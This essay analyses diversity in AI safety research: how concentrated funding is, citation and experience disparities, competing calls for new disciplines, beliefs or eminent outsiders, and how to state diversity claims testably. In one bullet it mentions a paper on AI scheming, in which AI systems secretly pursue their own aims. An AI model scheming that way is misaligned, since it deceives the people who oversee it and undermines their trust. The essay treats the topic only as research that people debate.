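Funding figures are easier to find for the organisations that give money than for the people who receive it. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders and gives clear 2025 amounts and expected 2026 amounts for nine of them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave about $400 million in 2025. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million.

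| Concentration among the nine funders | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $541 million | $1,780 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 74% | 56% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| CV | 2.02 | 1.55 |

Funding was very concentrated in 2025, with a Gini of 0.77. With nine funders, the highest possible Gini is 0.89 and the highest possible CV is 2.83. Funding should become less concentrated if the forecasts are right, largely because the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, is expected to give $250 million. Leaving out the three funders that gave nothing in 2025 would lower that year's Gini to 0.65. The amounts are often best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other.

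Disparity among funders and disparity among researchers are separate measures. If one of the nine funders paid for everything and gave every researcher the same amount, the Gini would be at its maximum for funders and zero for researchers. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that concentration should be judged by how much grantees rely on a funder. To do that, we would need to know what share of each organisation's income comes from its largest donor.

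The available figures suggest that grants are very unequal. A profile of Coefficient Giving on Manifund, a platform for funding projects, lists 189 grants from its main AI fund in 2025. They total $324.3 million, or about $1.7 million each on average, but range from $12,000 to $160 million. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, or about $380,000 each on average. FAR.AI, a single research organisation, obtained commitments in the same year worth nearly as much as that entire round, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

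These averages aren't enough to calculate a Gini coefficient or a coefficient of variation for recipients. The distribution of money among individual safety researchers is also unmeasured, and even a full list of grants wouldn't show it, because $10 million for an organisation of 50 people is less per person than $1 million for a team of two.

If exactly 800 applications had competed for the British government's 60 alignment grants and the winners had received equal amounts, the Gini coefficient of funding among applications would be 1 − 60/800, or 0.925. Unequal awards would raise it. This is a rough figure for a single competition, and many of the unsuccessful applicants presumably had other funding.

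### Citations, experience and computing power

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities.

Strauss and colleagues give exact totals for each institution only for generative AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind had 69,453 of the 198,704 citations, and the other ten institutions had between 7,136 and 19,701 each. Across the eleven institutions, citations have a Gini coefficient of 0.36 and a coefficient of variation of 0.92. The data seem to omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, but adding it would raise the Gini coefficient only to 0.38.

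Those indices probably understate disparity across the field, because Strauss and colleagues chose eleven prominent institutions and left out the many organisations with few citations. They also do not measure the standing of individuals. A junior employee at Google DeepMind may have less standing than a professor at New York University, which had the fewest citations of the eleven.

Roytburg and Miller come closer to measuring individual status. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared in 58 per cent of them. The figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and 38 per cent when they rewired the network at random, so much of the apparent disparity comes from a few people having many co-authors, which is common in science. An author's position in these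 chains also isn't an amount of a resource, so we can't use it to calculate a Gini for status.

The most complete distribution for individuals is of research experience. Bo and colleagues report how many of their 93 respondents had each number of years from 1 to 10 or more. The mean is 4.4 years and the SD is 2.7, so the CV is 0.61, and the Gini is 0.34. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because everyone with more than ten years is counted as having ten. Experience is also an imperfect guide to status, and in a field that has grown this quickly, someone with three years of experience may already lead a team.

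None of these sources reports how much computing power researchers or organisations have, so its distribution is unmeasured. The citation totals are the nearest substitute. The companies that lead in safety citations also train some of the most powerful AI models, so they probably have much more computing power than the universities do. Only internal records would show how much of it their safety teams can use.

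## What a call to diversify AI safety research asks for under each type

Many people have argued that AI safety research should be more diverse, and others have warned that the field should be careful about whom it lets in. Some are talking about disciplines, some about beliefs and some about status. A few switch between these within a single article.

### Calls for other disciplines

UK AISI makes the clearest call for variety. It said its 60 alignment projects span mathematics, economics and other fields because it believes progress "requires a multidisciplinary effort". When it invited applications, it also deliberately chose research areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrate.

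The grant announcement cites no research on diverse teams, but the best case for the programme doesn't need any. Suppose that eight approaches to alignment look equally promising and only one of them will work. A funder who backs one approach has a one in eight chance of picking the right one, while a funder who backs all eight is sure to include it and loses out only if an eighth of the money is too little to get results. This holds even if the eight groups never talk to each other. In one funded project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of advanced AI. They add variety to the programme even if everyone on their team is an economist.

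*AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, goes further and argues that the technical agenda is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. This approach studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. If hospital staff stop checking an AI system's advice because it is usually right, their habits are part of the danger, and a psychologist may notice this sooner than an engineer.

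Bo and colleagues concluded from experts' comments that the obstacle to bringing in research on people is access to knowledge and contacts, not disagreement about what matters. If they are right, the field could gain variety through introductions and shared events, without first settling disputes about beliefs. They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include human subjects superficially to make a study look valid. An index of variety can't detect a similar problem in a team, because a psychologist whose advice everyone ignores raises Blau's index as much as one whose advice changes the experiment.

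### Calls for other beliefs

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects to defining AI safety as work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. That definition may keep out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may turn people who doubt such predictions against safety measures in general. The paper's literature review found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. This is good evidence that people can do useful safety research without expecting a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that they would do it better on a team with people who expect one.

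People also disagree about how uniform the field's beliefs are. The forum post *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* calls for a wider variety of viewpoints. A reader replied that many, perhaps most, researchers know the arguments of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, but only partly agree with them.

Some calls combine variety and separation. In *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, 2023), researchers who had met at a workshop on the subject called for a diversity of methods, approaches and perspectives that would encourage constructive disagreement. Different methods are variety, and different perspectives may be separation, variety or both. However, theories of separation predict that much of the disagreement won't be constructive.

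Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in a publication about AI, covers all three types, with different evidence for each:

- For beliefs, it cites a paper on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims. The paper's authors fear that researchers who worry about rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as they think ape-language researchers did 50 years ago.
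- For knowledge, it reports complaints from specialists in language processing. They find that newcomers who study the inner workings of neural networks often reinvent existing methods.
- For money, it describes a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Coefficient Giving, one of these donors, is also Transformer's main funder.

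Each complaint has a different remedy. A sceptic might catch an over-interpreted experiment. A language-processing specialist, whatever they believe about AI catastrophe, could point out that a method already exists. Adding either person would not make funding less concentrated.

A team may also be able to get criticism without hiring a critic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of monoculture in the AI safety community. The paper proposes norms that would have researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. An opponent in another organisation could then check the work without spending every day with people who distrust them.

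Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* is about differences between organisations. He imagines some AI safety groups on the left and some on the right, some favouring a large role for the state and others markets. In practice they form a tight cluster, so a political setback for one hurts them all. This is an argument for separation between organisations, but staff within each one could still agree with each other.

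### The case for agreement on goals

Leong, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that organisations which forecast AI progress need diverse viewpoints to counter bias. But three people left one such organisation, Epoch AI, to found Mechanize, a company that provides training data to help AI replace human workers. Leong thinks this undermined the purpose of the forecasting and damaged trust. Researchers will share less with a forecaster who may later use the information to speed up AI, and funders will have less reason to pay for the forecasts. Leong also points out that hiring people empowers them, so an employer should consider what they may do after they leave.

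Another forum member replied that an organisation that hires only people who expect human-level AI soon will produce forecasts that merely reflect its hiring criteria. On this view, Epoch had to choose between having diverse viewpoints and being sure that nobody would leave to accelerate AI.

The choice is less stark if we treat forecasts and aims as separate attributes. Someone can expect human-level AI to take decades and still think that speeding it up is dangerous, a point made in a further reply. A team could therefore have a lot of separation in its forecasts and almost none in its aims. Leong's position is compatible with this, since it allows for empowering a wise and responsible person whose views are the opposite of one's own.

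Agreement also saves time. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that the process is much easier with people he already knows. If a catastrophe may be only a few years away, as many in the field believe, teams have few months to spare for building trust. The best evidence from working teams is the study of the moving company, where varied information helped more when members had similar values. It supports combining agreement on goals with a mix of disciplines, so it gives no reason to hire only machine-learning researchers.

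*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the opposing case about AI research in general. It argues that researchers shouldn't assume consensus on goals is necessary, or even best for science and society, and that pluralism can include how a field distributes resources among approaches. A field could follow this advice by funding several groups whose members agree on a goal that differs from the other groups' goals. A group could still agree on a bad goal and have no member who would object.

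### Calls for eminent outsiders

Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed prestigious fellowships that might pay people such as Fields Medal-winning mathematicians $5 million to work on alignment for a year. As evidence that offers can work, Colbourn mentioned the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who began working on alignment after an offer from OpenAI. By the time the proposal appeared, Colbourn thought a global moratorium on developing human-level AI was more urgent.

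The proposal is mainly about ability. Colbourn thought a lone genius might solve alignment, in which case it wouldn't matter how the genius differed from anyone else. Yudkowsky had already objected that people who excel where results are quick to check may do poorly where they aren't, and that funders couldn't tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn's answer was to test the idea, perhaps starting with a two-week retreat.

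If such a fellow joined seven researchers who each earn $150,000, the CV of the team's pay would be 2.12, and the maximum for eight people is 2.65. Colbourn imagined fellows working remotely, which might limit the resentment and deference but would also give them fewer chances to share their knowledge.

Eminent outsiders now enter AI safety research without fellowships. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, decided to join OpenAI to work on safety (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). He brings expertise in mathematics and a great deal of standing, but he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time, so he probably does not bring an opposing belief about whether the problem matters.

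*Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 forum post, urges people to reach leading mathematicians who might otherwise join AI companies without considering the risk. One reader doubted that growing the field helps, arguing that its average strategic competence falls as more people enter. This objection is about average competence, which can fall without any change in diversity.

Here is how six of these positions fit the typology.

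| Source | What it favours | Attribute and type | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Projects from many fields | Discipline: variety | A stated belief |
| Futerman | Pluralism | Methods: variety. Perspectives: separation, variety or both | The judgement of workshop participants |
| Transformer | Less insularity | Beliefs, knowledge and funding: all three types | Interviews and a historical comparison |
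| Leicht | Organisations across the political spectrum | Policy positions: separation | An argument about shared political risk |
| Leong | Caution about whom to hire | Aims: less separation | The founding of Mechanize |
| Colbourn | Eminent, highly paid fellows | Pay and standing: more disparity | Examples of successful recruitment |

### One vacancy and three candidates

The three types lead to different choices when a team can hire only one person. Suppose an AI safety team has five machine-learning researchers, a mathematician and a philosopher. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are 40, 40, 50, 50, 50, 60 and 60 per cent, and each controls a research budget of 10 units.

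The candidates are a machine-learning researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent, an economist who puts it at 50 per cent, and a famous machine-learning researcher who also puts it at 50 per cent. The first two would get the usual budget of 10, and the famous researcher would bring 80.

| Team | Blau's index of disciplines | SD of estimates | CV of budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven | 0.45 | 7.6 | 0 |
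| With the sceptic | 0.41 | **16.5** | 0 |
| With the economist | **0.56** | 7.1 | 0 |
| With the famous researcher | 0.41 | 7.1 | **1.23** |

Each of these hires raises only one of the indices, but the team could announce any of them as making it more diverse. The sceptic slightly reduces variety by raising the share of machine-learning researchers from five sevenths to three quarters. The economist slightly reduces separation because their estimate matches the average.

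Harrison and Klein would expect the sceptic to bring distrust and personal conflict, and the economist to bring new information and better decisions. The famous researcher controls 53 per cent of the money, so they would expect colleagues to defer, compete for favour or keep their doubts to themselves. Under the categorisation-elaboration model, we can't make a firm prediction for any of the three until we know whether members feel threatened and are willing to share what they know.

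The SD doesn't show whether the sceptic has an ally. The Wikipedia editors' accounts suggest that a lone dissenter can have a particularly hard time, so hiring a second sceptic at 5 per cent might help the first. But it would also raise the SD again, from 16.5 to 19.9, which suggests more trouble.

Hiring the sceptic also lowers the team's average estimate from 50 to 44.4 per cent, so if the team then publishes less alarming papers, the cause may be the lower average rather than the greater spread. The effect of hiring a sceptical economist would be even harder to assess, because it would raise both Blau's index, to 0.56, and the SD, to 16.5. If the team's work then improved, nobody could tell from this case alone whether the economics or the scepticism had helped.

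### Evidence about the wrong type

Meta-analyses found small gains from a variety of professions, which is a reason to hire the economist but not the sceptic, who has the same training as most of the team. People often make the mistake of citing gains from varied knowledge as a reason to hire opponents. A sceptic may know something the others don't, such as why an earlier prediction of danger failed, but then that knowledge is the reason to hire them.

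Better arguments for hiring the sceptic come from Wikipedia's polarised teams and from Page's identity, in which the variance of a group's forecasts offsets its members' errors. Hiring the sceptic raises the variance from 57 to 271, but the identity doesn't guarantee that the team's average forecast will improve. If no catastrophe happens, the squared error of that average falls from 2,500 to 1,969. If one does happen, it rises from 2,500 to 3,094, because the sceptic's forecast moves the average away from the truth and its error outweighs the extra variance.

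The reverse mistake is to cite conflict over values as a reason to reject new disciplines. Differences in values do tend to harm teamwork, but the economist in this example has the same estimate of risk as the team's average member, and may share its goals too. Leong comes close to this mistake in calling the economics of transformative AI overrated, partly because economics makes people too "normy" about AI's effects, which judges a discipline by the beliefs its members are likely to hold. Leong has other reasons, including economists' poor record of predicting AI progress, but does not object to variety in general and would welcome economics as one of several disciplines in a project.

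Discipline and belief could still be correlated. If most economists who apply think that the risk is negligible, hiring economists will increase separation as well as variety. Bo and colleagues found no clear sign of such a correlation in their small survey, and an employer can ask each candidate what they believe.

It is also a mistake to count an eminent outsider as variety and ignore the inequality that comes with the appointment. The famous researcher in the example adds no new discipline. A famous mathematician with a budget of 80 would raise Blau's index to 0.53, but the coefficient of variation would still be 1.23. Greer and colleagues found that hierarchy did more harm in teams whose members had different specialised skills. The mathematician may therefore bring knowledge the team lacks while making everyone else less likely to contribute theirs.

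The team could avoid some of that inequality by paying the mathematician the normal salary and putting the extra 70 units into a fund that all eight members control equally. The CV of budgets would then be zero. The mathematician would still have the same reputation, and the others might still defer to them.

### Beliefs as positions or as kinds

Whether a belief about AI risk counts as separation depends on which part of the belief the researcher records and what effect they expect it to have.

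Someone who calls for "a wider range of beliefs about risk" could want either of two very different teams. In the first, all eight members put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, but each studies a different threat, such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, deceptive AI systems or the seizure of political power. The SD of their estimates is zero, and Blau's index for the threats they study is 0.875. In the second, all eight members study deceptive AI systems, but four put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and four at 95 per cent. Their Blau score is zero, and the SD of their estimates is 45, close to the maximum of 50.

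The choice between the two measures should depend on the effect the researcher expects. If colleagues distrust people whose estimates are far from their own, the relevant attribute is each member's probability estimate, and the standard deviation is a suitable index. If a member who studies pandemics would notice a danger that seven experts on deception would miss, the relevant attribute is each member's main threat, and Blau's index is suitable. A researcher who expects both effects can record both attributes and include them in the same model.

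Treating each probability as a category would not be a good compromise, because Blau's index would rise by the same amount whether the original team of seven hired someone who gave a probability of 5 per cent or 45 per cent.

Team members who study different threats can also split into camps. If a funder announces that it will support work on only one of the eight threats, members of the first team may start to argue that the others' threats are unimportant. The researcher should then measure, on a scale, how important each member thinks a given threat is.

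### A varied field with uniform teams

Many of the published calls are about diversity across the field, while most of the evidence is about diversity within teams. A field can have the highest possible score on Blau's index while every team in it scores zero. For example, a field might have 64 people, eight from each of eight disciplines, working in eight teams of eight. If each team contains only one discipline, the index is 0.875 for the field and zero for every team. If each team instead has one member from each discipline, the index is 0.875 for both the field and every team.

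When teams are the same size, the field's Blau index is the sum of two parts:

field index = average team index + ΣVar(pᵢ)

Here Var(pᵢ) is the variance, across teams, of the share of members in discipline i. The second part measures how much the teams differ from each other. The single-discipline teams have an average index of zero and differ from each other by 0.875. The fully mixed teams have an average index of 0.875 and don't differ. If every team had four members from each of two disciplines, and every discipline appeared in two teams, the average index would be 0.5 and the difference between teams would be 0.375.

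With a fixed set of people, more variety inside teams means less variety between them. Mixed teams suit a problem that no discipline can solve alone, such as designing an experiment that is sound both as machine learning and as psychology, while teams that differ from one another suit a problem for which nobody yet knows the right approach. Eight fully mixed teams might all settle on similar compromises, and AI safety research would lose some of the variety that UK AISI hopes to gain by funding different fields. Studies of mixed teams don't compare one portfolio of projects with another, so they can't show whether UK AISI's programme is a good idea.

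Separation works the same way, with variance in place of Blau's index. If everyone in four teams puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and everyone in four others puts it at 95 per cent, the SD is 45 across the field and zero in every team. Teammates have no reason to argue about the risk, but the two sides may ignore each other's papers. Disparity can also exist between teams whose members are equals. For example, researchers at a company may all have the same computing budget, and it may be far larger than the one each researcher at a university has.

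### How to state a claim that someone could test

Anyone who calls for more diversity, or doubts that it would help, can make the claim testable by specifying five things:

1. The attribute. "Perspectives" is too vague, because it could mean disciplines, estimates of risk or political views. If two attributes matter, such as forecasts and aims, they need separate claims.
2. The type, with a reason. A main threat counts as variety if people who study different threats notice different dangers, but this has to be argued before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a defender can relabel harmful variety as separation.
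3. The level. A claim about teams needs data on who works with whom. A claim about the field needs a comparison between fields, periods or funding programmes.
4. The index, and the details that affect it. For Blau's index, these include whether all of machine learning is one category. For the CV, they include whether someone could really have none of the resource. The average needs reporting alongside the SD or the CV, because a new member usually changes both.
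5. The expected outcome, including its direction, its rough size and a result that would count against the claim. "Better research" could mean more original papers, fewer mistakes or more accurate forecasts, and a hire may improve one and harm another.

The economist's claim might be that more variety of discipline within AI safety teams, measured by Blau's index with machine learning as a single category, leads to more original research. In earlier studies, variety of profession correlated with creative work at 0.18. A study would need about 240 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. With eight people in each team, that is 1,920 researchers, more than the estimated size of the whole field in 2025. A more practical test would follow fewer teams before and after they hire someone from a new discipline, and record whether the newcomer mentions things that nobody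 else on the team knew and whether the others use them.
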